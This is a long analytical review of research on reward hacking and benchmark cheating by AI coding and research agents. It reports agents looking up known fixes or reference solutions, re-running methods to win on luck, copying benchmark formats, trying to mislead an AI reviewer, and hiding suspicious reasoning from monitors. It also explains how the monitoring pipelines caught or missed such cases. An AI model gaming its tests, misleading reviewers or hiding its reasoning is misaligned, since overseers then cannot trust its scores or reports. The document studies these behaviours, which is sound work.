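Poolside, which develops AI models for coding, describes a hack it found during training in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. One of its training runs improved by 20% over a weekend on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems. The new score of about 64% would have put the model in first place, above larger and more mature ones. The developers became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump, and they found that the agent was searching the projects' recorded history for the reference solution.

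Poolside later removed this history from the tasks and checked its final evaluation runs with an AI judge and manual review. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports no significant reward hacking in those runs. A leaderboard checked this way may contain fewer hacks near the top than further down, particularly if organisers examine only the leading entries.

### Cheating among automated alignment researchers

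Chen and colleagues looked for cheating at every rank. After each run, Claude Sonnet 5 read the records of the agents' work in chunks, including their reasoning, and rated each chunk for suspicion from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or more meant a clear attempt to cheat, even if the agent later gave up or something blocked it. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each flagged record in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 trajectories (2.4%), each of which is the record of one proposed method. Some of the 39 involved more than one kind of cheating:

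- In 26, the agent ran the same model again in the hope of a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In 10, it created training data that copied the format of a benchmark.
- In 8, it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approves proposals.

Only one of the 39 reached the top three of its leaderboard. It was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well.

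There are too few cases to show that cheating goes with low scores. Each of the ten faults has one leaderboard, so there are 30 places in the top three. If cheating were unrelated to rank, the 39 cases would fill about 0.7 of those places on average, so the one case there is roughly what chance would produce. A count of one is also compatible with cheating being far rarer in the top three than elsewhere, or about seven times as common.

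The agents' code also had to pass a review before it could be scored. One AI monitor rejected any method that used benchmark data or the output of a larger model, and another rejected code that did not match its written description. This review probably stopped some of the hacks that would have gained the most points. Re-runs pass more easily because they contain no new code to reject, which may be partly why they make up two-thirds of the confirmed cases. The 2.4% therefore comes from a system with strong precautions, and the hacks that remained may have been unusually weak.

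Nobody knows what share of the cheating the later monitoring caught. The second reading can remove false alarms but can't recover cases the first one missed. If successful cheats are harder to detect, as the earlier discussion of detector error suggested they may be, missed cases would be most likely in the top ranks. One missed case in the top three would double the count. Chen and colleagues also say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that kept its aims out of its written reasoning could have been harder to catch.

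Re-runs raise another problem because an agent has most to gain from re-running a method that already scores near the top. When it does so, the high score leads to the hack, and the re-run's score mostly reflects the quality of the original method. A better test would compare each re-run with the average of all scores for the same model. For other kinds of cheating, researchers could compare the scores of all confirmed cases, not only the one in the top three, with those of honest methods for the same fault at the same stage of the run. Matching by stage matters because scores rose over time along with the methods' complexity.

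### An audit of successful solutions

The hack rate is much higher in an audit by Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that 63% of the successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. The benchmark's problems come from public software projects that have already fixed them, so an agent with internet access can look up the fix.

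Cursor used an AI auditor to examine 731 runs. The auditor saw the problem and the full record of the agent's work, but not whether the run had passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's recorded history. One agent found a page that exposed the hidden tests and the reference solution.

The 63% doesn't show whether hacks were more common in successful runs than in failed ones. Jain gives no rate for the failures, and if the agent also retrieved a fix in 63% of those, there would be no association. The other figures are consistent with a rate anywhere from 17% to 86% for the failed runs, depending on how much the 57% and 9% groups overlap. This range assumes that 87.1% of the audited runs passed, which is the model's reported score, and that both percentages are shares of all 731 runs. Retrieval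 could therefore have been much rarer among the failures than among the successes, or more common.

The audit gives a better idea of how common retrieval was overall. With a pass rate of 87.1%, the successful runs that retrieved a fix make up about 55% of all runs. Failures are only 12.9%, so the overall rate must lie between 55% and 68%, depending on how many of them retrieved a fix. When most runs pass, the hack rate among passes is a good guide to the overall rate, but it still can't be compared with the rate among failures, which is unknown.

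Other organisations also audit only successes. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* announces that an AI judge will check every passing run submitted. This is reasonable for protecting a leaderboard, since a failed run gains no points from a hack, but it leaves researchers without the checked failures they would need to study the association between scores and hacking.

*Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a benchmark in which agents predict how scientific results will rank, scored runs whether or not they were flagged for a possible shortcut, so the two groups can be compared. A run was flagged if the agent encountered information identifying the source study. On the same tasks, 41% of flagged runs and 42% of unflagged runs beat a threshold for chance performance. In another comparison, which also accounted for which system produced each run, flagged runs did slightly better,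 but the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.094). A flagged run is also not necessarily a hack, since the agent may not have used the identifying information.

Cursor also reran the benchmark with less access to known fixes. It removed each project's history before the agent started and restored it only for scoring. It blocked internet access except to approved sites for downloading software packages. Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point.

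These drops are better evidence than the 63% of how much retrieval raised scores, because the model and the tasks stayed the same. They also show why the share of hacked successes is a poor measure of score inflation. If every retrieved solution had counted as a failure, Opus 4.8 Max would have scored about 32%. With restricted access, it scored 73.0%, so it could apparently solve most of those problems without the known fix. The 14-point drop is about a quarter of the 55% of runs that both retrieved a fix and passed.

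The drop still only approximates what hacking gained. Blocking the internet also stops an agent from reading documentation, a normal part of programming, so some of the lost points may have come from honest work. Jain notes that the size of the drops and the frequency of hacking depend on the instructions, and that agents hacked more when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor also used copies of the tasks from before SWE-bench's developers removed future fixes from the projects' history.

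Cursor has a commercial interest in the result because it competes with other developers of coding models and promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses non-public code, as an alternative to public ones. However, it reported that its own model had the largest drop of any it tested on SWE-bench Pro, which reflects poorly on its product. Poolside separately discovered hacks through project history on the same benchmark. This supports the claim that the route exists, but not Cursor's estimate of how often agents use it.

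## Whether higher-scoring models hack more

Someone choosing between AI models may want to know whether the highest-scoring ones also hack the most. A pattern across models need not hold across the outputs of any one model.

Suppose three models attempt the same tasks:

| Model | Average score of honest runs | Average score of hacked runs | Hack rate | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 10% | 81 |
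| B | 60 | 80 | 30% | 66 |
| C | 40 | 70 | 50% | 55 |

Hacked runs score higher than honest ones within every model, but across the three models, the higher-scoring ones hack less. If A and C swap hack rates and nothing else changes, the overall averages become 85, 66 and 43, and the higher-scoring models hack more, even though a hack affects a run's score in the same way as before. The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that a pattern among groups also holds among their members.

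### Studies that disagree

In his review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero calls the results on how often models hack mixed. On his reading, Cursor found that more capable models generally hack more, except for the GPT models, and *ImpossibleBench* found the same, except for the Claude models. *SpecBench* found the opposite. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

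Rogero is more confident that hacks have become more sophisticated. In an early example, a program playing a boat-racing game went in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race. In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the encrypted answers online. Two attempts succeeded and sixteen failed. The evidence consists mostly of individual incidents, and recent agents have tools and internet access that the boat program lacked. Hacks can also become more elaborate without becoming more frequent.

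*SpecBench* disagrees with the other studies partly because of what it counts. Zhao and colleagues compared each model's average gap between visible and hidden tests with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Stronger models had smaller gaps. The paper names eight models but only plots their results, without the values needed to calculate a rank correlation. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated.)

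All the models scored nearly the same on the visible tests, so the differences in the gap come almost entirely from the hidden tests. The trend therefore mostly means that models with higher MMLU scores write software that works better. When Zhao and colleagues inspected programs by hand, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, an agent had written features that worked separately but failed together, which they do not regard as deliberate hacking.

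They also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under close human supervision, without using *SpecBench*. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests but 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. Stronger models could therefore show a smaller gap and still do more deliberate hacking.

### Two recent rankings

*CheatBench*, the set of tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, counts both successful and failed attempts. Phan and colleagues tested nine agents in ten categories. The table gives the percentage of runs with an attempted hack, except in two rows. The software row counts tasks instead of runs, and the sycophancy row measures how far a model's estimates shift towards the user's views.

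| Category | Claude Opus 5.5 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 | GPT-6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 62 | 82 | 92 | 90 | 75 | 95 | 52 | 98 | 98 |
| Images | 10 | 57 | 70 | 90 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Writing | 0 | 0 | 5 | 35 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Drawing | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 56 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
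| Arithmetic | 10 | 80 | 43 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Biology | 20 | 10 | 35 | 70 | 95 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Office work | 0 | 45 | 100 | 55 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 55 |
| Games | 0 | 50 | 2 | 25 | 34 | 82 | 0 | 93 | 100 |
| Sycophancy | 10 | 16 | 9 | 9 | 20 | 12 | 35 | 16 | 11 |
| Software | 0 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 53 | 0 | 68 | 5 | 15 |
| Overall | 11 | 39 | 46 | 47 | 70 | 72 | 75 | 75 | 78 |

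The models' ranking by cheating rate depends on the category of work. DeepSeek V4 Pro has one of the highest overall rates but never cheated at board games and had the lowest rate in mathematics. GPT-6 Sol cheated on every writing task and no software task. The overall rate weights all ten categories equally, so a different mix of work would produce a different ranking.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI risks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, hack rates over 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had a rate of 4.1%, and Grok 4.7 had 50.9%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. Gray Swan's own announcement (2026) gives slightly different figures,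 with rates from 0.7% to 9.5% for five OpenAI and Anthropic models.

If the scenarios have equal weight, a model that always hacked in one scenario and never in the others would have a rate of 4%. A single scenario could therefore explain the difference between 0.8% and 4.1%, but explaining the difference between 4.1% and 50.9% would require at least twelve.

Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, Gray Swan's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (the developer of Gemini 3.8 Flash) and xAI (the developer of Grok 4.7), and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself, controls the findings and has a published policy on conflicts of interest.

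Three models appear in both rankings under the same name. Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest hack rate of the three in both, while the order of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 is reversed. Neither ranking pairs its hack rates with a separate measure of capability, so they don't show whether more capable models hacked more.

### Finding a shortcut and using it

When an agent has to discover a shortcut before it can use it, its hack rate is a product:

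hack rate = share of runs that find the shortcut × share of those runs that use it

For example, a strong model that finds the shortcut in 90% of runs and uses it in 40% of those has a hack rate of 36%. A weaker model that finds it in half of its runs and uses it in 60% of those has a rate of 30%. The strong model hacks more often overall, although it is less likely to use a shortcut it has found.

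Phan and colleagues tested two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on locating photographs, creative writing, protein design and office work. The older models found fewer of the planted clues than newer models from the same developers, and cheated less often after finding one.

The size of the difference between older and newer models depends on the developer. The average cheating rate across the four tasks, using all available runs, is about 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but about 56% for GPT-5 and 61% for GPT-6 Astra. Which OpenAI model cheated more also depends on the task. GPT-5 cheated in 95% of writing runs and 5% of protein design runs, compared with 35% and 70% for GPT-6 Astra. The newer models also differ from the older ones in training and agent software as well as in capability.

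A model can also have a low hack rate because it does little work. In *BAITBENCH*, where agents build models that predict a target from a table of data, Prasad and colleagues report the lowest rate for Kimi K2.5, at 20.8%. But 99 of its 178 runs contained no logged experiments. In the other 79, its hack rate was 46.8%, close to GPT-5.4's 50.0%.

### How often and by how much

A model that hacks often may gain little from each hack. An earlier study, included as an appendix to Zhao and colleagues' *SpecBench*, measured how often three models hacked and how much they gained from each hack. On Kernel-Bench, agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. The proxy score was the speed of the program on its own, and the reference score was the speed of a full training job that used it. An optimisation counted as a hack if it improved the proxy score but not the reference score.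 On ALE-Bench, agents wrote algorithms for problems such as scheduling, and the reference score came from a larger, hidden set of cases.

The gap in this table is the proxy improvement minus the reference improvement, each relative to its starting value:

| Benchmark | Model | Hack rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-Bench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 0.696 |
| Kernel-Bench | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 0.765 |
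| Kernel-Bench | GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 0.959 |
| ALE-Bench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.3% | 0.827 |
| ALE-Bench | Gemini 3 Pro | 43.3% | 2.239 |
| ALE-Bench | GPT-5.1-Codex | 55.7% | 1.843 |

On Kernel-Bench, models that hacked more often had smaller gaps. The rank correlation between hack frequency and gap is −1, but with only three models, exactly opposite orders would occur by chance one time in six. On ALE-Bench, the order of the models by hack rate is the reverse of that on Kernel-Bench, and the rank correlation is +0.5. Some of these figures are also very uncertain. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's gap on ALE-Bench has a margin of ±2.104.

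The paper doesn't specify whether the average gap covers all optimisations or only the hacks. If it covers all of them, it already measures the total inflation. If it covers only the hacks, multiplying it by the hack rate gives 0.68 for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.58 for Claude Opus 4.5 on Kernel-Bench. On either reading, GPT-5.1-Codex's scores were more inflated, even though it hacked less often. The definition also includes some honest work, because a program can run faster on its own without speeding up the whole job.

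### The software around the model

Developers usually supply their own agent software (a "harness" or "scaffold"), which gives a model its tools and manages its work. A comparison of models that each use their own developer's software is therefore partly a comparison of the software.

Prasad and colleagues checked this by rerunning two *BAITBENCH* agents with the same software, OpenCode. GPT-5.4's hack rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% over 112 matched comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0% over 97. After averaging across combinations of task, dataset size and instructions, the changes were +4.7 and −4.2 percentage points. Neither change was statistically significant, and they concluded that agent software doesn't explain the differences between models.

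That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. The difference between the two models fell from 20.2 points with their own software to 9.0 with OpenCode. Some of that drop may be noise, because the test had only about 100 comparisons per model, but the test can't rule out that the software accounts for a large part of the original difference.

In *CheatBench*, the software made a much larger difference for one model. Phan and colleagues ran six models with their developers' software and, separately, with a general program called Terminus-2. They left out the sycophancy category, which doesn't use agent software. Muse Spark 1.3's average rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%, moving it from the lowest of the six to the highest. GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51.7% to 49.2%. The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.03 for all six models and 0.8 without Muse Spark.

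Gabor and colleagues tested many models on *EvilGenie* with the same program. This removes differences in software, but the program may still suit some models better than others.

### Tasks that strong models can do honestly

Strong models can look more honest than weak ones on a set of tasks because they have less need to hack. Suppose two models each hack in half of the runs in which their honest attempt fails. If the stronger model's honest attempts fail 5% of the time and the weaker model's fail 50% of the time, their hack rates are 2.5% and 25%. On tasks that neither can do, both hack 50% of the time.

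Many *CheatBench* tasks remove this advantage because their checkers don't accept honest work. The photo-location task scores answers against random coordinates, the jigsaw checker rejects the true number of pieces, and every valid entry in the drawing competition stays in sixth place. The agents don't know this, so strong and weak models both fail repeatedly when they work honestly. This makes it easier to compare models' tendency to cheat, but a strong model probably cheats more on these tasks than on work it can complete honestly.

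### Instructions and suspicion of a test

Models may behave better if they recognise a test of honesty. Phan and colleagues found no sign of this. Agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs in which they said they suspected such a test and 62.3% of the others. But an agent that suspects a planted shortcut has usually found it, and finding it also makes cheating possible. A fairer comparison would include only runs in which the agent found the shortcut. Models can also suspect a test without writing it down.

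Small changes in the instructions affect models very differently. Phan and colleagues added one sentence to the tasks for four models:

| Added sentence | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% | 74.9% |
| "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work." | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 79.6% |
| "Don't cheat!" | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% | 58.9% |

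Muse Spark has the lowest rate of the four without a reminder, and GPT-6 Astra has the lowest with either reminder. A benchmark that explicitly forbids cheating therefore measures something different from one that leaves the rule implied. Some of the difference may come from how models interpret an unclear task. In a chess test, another researcher asked agents to beat the best chess programs, which no agent can do by its own play. When Phan and colleagues changed the goal to showing chess ability against other players, GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30% to zero, over 20 games each.

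### Training against hacking

Developers also try to train hacking out of their models. Anthropic, for instance, undid a training run after its agents learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. If the developers of the most capable models also do the most to prevent hacking, capability will seem to reduce hacking even if it doesn't. Training can also make hacking harder to detect. Rogero notes that models penalized for suspicious reasoning during training can learn to hide that reasoning and continue to hack.

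Comparing a large and a small model from the same developer removes some of these differences. In *BAITBENCH*, Claude Opus 4.6 hacked in 76.1% of runs and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 69.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked in 62.2% and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash in 65.3%. The two differences go in opposite directions, and both are within the margin of error. Models from the same developer may still have been trained differently. On *CheatBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 differ by 35 percentage points.

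### Capability scores that contain hacks

A benchmark score used to measure capability may include points gained by hacking. Suppose two models can each solve 60% of a benchmark honestly, and one gains another 15 points by looking up answers. That model appears both more capable and more prone to hacking, but the apparent link between capability and hacking comes from the hacks counted in its score.

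Hacking can inflate the benchmark scores used to measure capability. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) identifies eight recurring flaws that let agents score well on benchmarks without doing the task. When Cursor restricted access to known fixes, some models' scores fell sharply. METR did not consider its results for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measure of the model's abilities because the model cheated so often. A study of capability and hacking therefore needs to measure capability on separate tasks that agents have no known way to hack. *SpecBench* uses MMLU, which avoids most of the flaws in agent benchmarks, but a multiple-choice test of knowledge is a crude measure of how well a model can build software.

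### What a dozen models can establish

Even without these problems, a dozen models are too few to estimate any trend precisely. If twelve independent models had a rank correlation of 0.5 between capability and hack rate, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.8, which includes both no relation and a very strong one.

Models from the same developer are also not independent, because they share data and training methods. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* covers 13 models from four developers. If a developer's methods completely determined its models' hack rates, those 13 models would count as only four independent data points. With four points, the ranking by score would exactly match or exactly reverse the ranking by hack rate one time in twelve by chance. More runs per model would make each hack rate more precise but would not add developers.

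Such a sample can show that particular agents differ on particular tasks. In *BAITBENCH*, the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 (76.1%) and GPT-5.4 (50.0%) is far larger than their margins of error, which are about 6 and 7 points. The sample can also rule out the idea that a model's capability determines a single, fixed hack rate. Without any change to the models, different agent software raised Muse Spark 1.3's average rate by 55 percentage points, and one added sentence lowered GPT-6 Astra's by more than 40. By comparison, the full range across *CheatBench*'s nine agents is 67 points.

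## What happens when a grader's score is optimised

Researchers can test claim (e), that optimisation pressure leads to more hacking, by pushing one model towards higher scores and measuring what changes. This avoids the differences in developers, tasks and agent software that make comparisons across models hard to interpret.

### A reference score that rises and then falls

Researchers had often seen a model get worse after too much training against an imperfect score, but human ratings were too expensive for careful measurement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a *reward model*, a language model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer and gives each answer a score. This model had 6 billion parameters and supplied the reference score. It also labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers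 used to train and test smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The smaller models supplied the proxy score.

They optimised the proxy score in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a model writes n answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. In reinforcement learning, they train the model to get higher proxy scores.

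To measure how far each method moved the outputs away from those of the starting model, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each output of the optimised system, divide its probability under that system by its probability under the starting model and take the natural logarithm. The average of these logarithms is the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

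KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence. Keeping the best of 10 answers gives a d of about 1.2, and keeping the best of 1,000 gives about 2.4. Two formulas fitted the reference score:

- **Best-of-n:** R = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R = d(α − β log d)

R is the average reference score minus the starting model's average. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks. The reference score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, the score would peak at d = 2, which means keeping the best of about 150 answers. The gain would be gone at d = 4, which means keeping the best of about 24 million.

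In the reinforcement learning formula, the loss depends on log d, which grows more slowly than d. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The formula's slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds very close to that point. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions for n up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β, so the reference score fell only after more optimisation.

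Independent, normally distributed grading noise can't explain the fall in the reference score. Such noise widens the gap between the two scores as the proxy score rises, but the reference score keeps rising too, as in the earlier example of two graders with independent errors. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the proxy model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping.

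The best-of-n result also bears on claim (b), the association within a task, because the method only selects among answers that the starting model would write anyway. If a higher proxy score never meant a lower average reference score, raising n could not lower the average reference score. It did, so some of the answers at the top of the proxy ranking must have been worse than answers slightly below them. In the made-up case, keeping the best of ten answers would still be far from the point where this matters.

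Gao and colleagues did not label hacks, though, so we can't infer the number of hacks from a lower reference score. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately. The reference was itself a reward model, so it may share errors with the proxies.

Later work found a similar curve without a separate proxy model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on human preferences, and used GPT-4's comparisons of answers as the reference. The formula from reinforcement learning fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

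KL divergence is a poor unit for comparing optimisation pressure between methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same point, and a model can change a great deal without affecting either the proxy score or the reference score. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the reference score against the proxy score instead.

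### Training with a weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues did a similar experiment with rubrics. They trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four times with identical settings, twice on medical questions and twice on science questions. For each subject, one run used a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and the other a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading AI models gave the reference scores.

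Every 25 training steps, they calculated an *exploitation rate*, the share of newly gained credit that the panel rejects:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

The sums run over all the criteria for 300 test prompts, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training grader now marks the criterion as met but did not 25 steps earlier, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Each is 0 otherwise. For example, if the grader newly accepts criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the panel rejects only the second, the rate is 30%.

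| Subject | Training grader | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak grader on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both began near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although they earned higher reference scores than the smaller model. Gao and colleagues also found that model size made little difference to over-optimisation, but they compared only two sizes.

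The exploitation rate can rise without more hacking. Suppose a model gains 100 new credits early in training and 39 are undeserved, a rate of 39%. If it later gains only 60, because it has already met the easier criteria honestly, and another 39 are undeserved, the rate is 65%. Other evidence from these runs is harder to explain this way. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450 while the weak grader's score kept rising, so the model was gaining credit from the weak grader that the panel did not give.

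The gap between the rates in the weak-grader and strong-grader runs is also hard to interpret, because each rate counts credit given by that run's own grader. Even on the untrained model's answers, the weak grader wrongly marked a criterion as met in 10.3% of its medical judgements and 19.8% of its science judgements, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for the strong grader. The change in rates during training is better evidence of what the models learned, since the rate rose only in the runs with the weak grader.

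Training did not seem to produce new kinds of exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues had an AI model classify all 53,447 cases of undeserved credit. In 36.0% the answer met only part of a criterion, in 34.6% the grader credited something the answer never stated, and in 29.4% the answer only covered a related topic. These shares barely changed during training or between graders. Many of the cases may therefore be ordinary grading errors that became more common as the trained model wrote more of the kind of text that causes them.

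The HealthBench score of the medical model trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model lost about a fifth of its gain (19% by the paper's table, 25% in its text) but still finished above the untrained model. The medical model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 on the same test at step 350 and finished at 0.316.

The weak grader's scores did not show the decline, because they were highest at or near the end of training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign by having the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measuring how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In each of the four runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak.

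Each configuration has only one trained model, so nobody knows how much the curves would vary with different random seeds. The reference panel is also imperfect. When checked against grades from medical and science experts, its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and failures equal weight. The weak grader was not far behind, with 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The experts had graded answers from older models, so the comparison doesn't test the panel on the unusual answers that training produced.

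### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a flawless grader misses faults that the rubric leaves out, such as padding. To separate this problem from grader error, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the final medical model from the strong-grader run with the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's average rating was 1.07 higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall.

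The rubric-free judges' instructions may have contributed to this reversal. The judges had to pay special attention to factual correctness and score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. The original model wrote the shorter answers, so the instructions probably helped it.

The preference for the original was also weaker on HealthBench questions. The rubric-free judges chose it by majority vote on 57% of the questions with a clear winner, compared with 82% in the main test. HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults, which fits the explanation that the main rubrics penalised too few faults. But the two tests also use different questions, so the rubrics may not be the only reason for the difference.

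Training with a stronger grader reduced the loss in overall quality but did not eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Training with a known bias

Real graders have many biases at once, so it is difficult to tell which one a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built CHERRL, a training environment that adds one known bias to the score of an ordinary AI judge:

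training score = ordinary score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The feature could be certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench. They can count this kind of hack directly because they know which feature earns the bonus.

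Hacking emerged in six of the eight settings. The table compares the step at which it began with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. The odds ratio divides the odds that a successful answer has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it. The researchers judged success by the ordinary score, without the bonus.

| Feature | Dataset | Early odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
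|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessing | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |

Hacking began later when the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers. The rank correlation between odds ratio and starting step is −0.83, though it comes from only six runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that as the model learns the task, a feature common in good answers becomes more frequent, which gives training more chances to reinforce it, while a feature common in bad answers becomes rarer.

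No hacking appeared in the other two settings, blessings on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that the model rarely produced those features by chance, so it had little opportunity to learn that they earned a bonus. Optimising for a high score may therefore have no effect on a particular hack until the model has tried it.

The bias also reduced the quality of the final models. A model trained on HealthBench without any bonus scored 47.4 on that benchmark, compared with 44.4 with the bonus for certain words, 43.2 for blessings and 36.1 for self-praise. The model scored 42.8 before this training, so two of the three hacking models were still slightly better than the one they started from.

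The bonus was large, since any answer with an ordinary score above 0.5 counted as a success. The relation between the odds ratio and the onset of hacking was similar with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, but a real judge's bias may be much smaller and less consistent. The ordinary score is also part of the training reward, so the model could learn to exploit the biases of the judge that gives that score.

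### Can a fixed bias explain diverging scores?

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked two judges' scores while a model was being trained. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training score and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the reference score. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the model's answers to questions from benchmarks outside the training data.

On difficult HealthBench questions, the training judge's score and the reference score both rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the reference score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

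Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't produce this pattern, because it would move that judge's whole curve up or down by the same amount. This is true if the bias is the same for every answer, but a bias that depends on some feature of the answers can change the judge's average score as that feature becomes more common.

Suppose training makes answers 5 points better, and the training judge scores them accurately. The share of long answers also rises from 10% to 60%, and the reference judge always takes 20 points off a long answer. The reference judge's average penalty grows from 2 points to 12, so its average score falls by 5 even though quality has risen by 5. The two judges' average scores move 10 points apart without any hacking or any change in how either judge grades.

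Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out that the reference judge's errors depend on the model's outputs, which changed greatly. Late in the science run, every answer reached the maximum length. But they also found other signs of hacking. Late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. At step 600 of the medical run, the training judge accepted 41.5% of criteria that the reference judge rejected, while the reverse happened for 2.5%.

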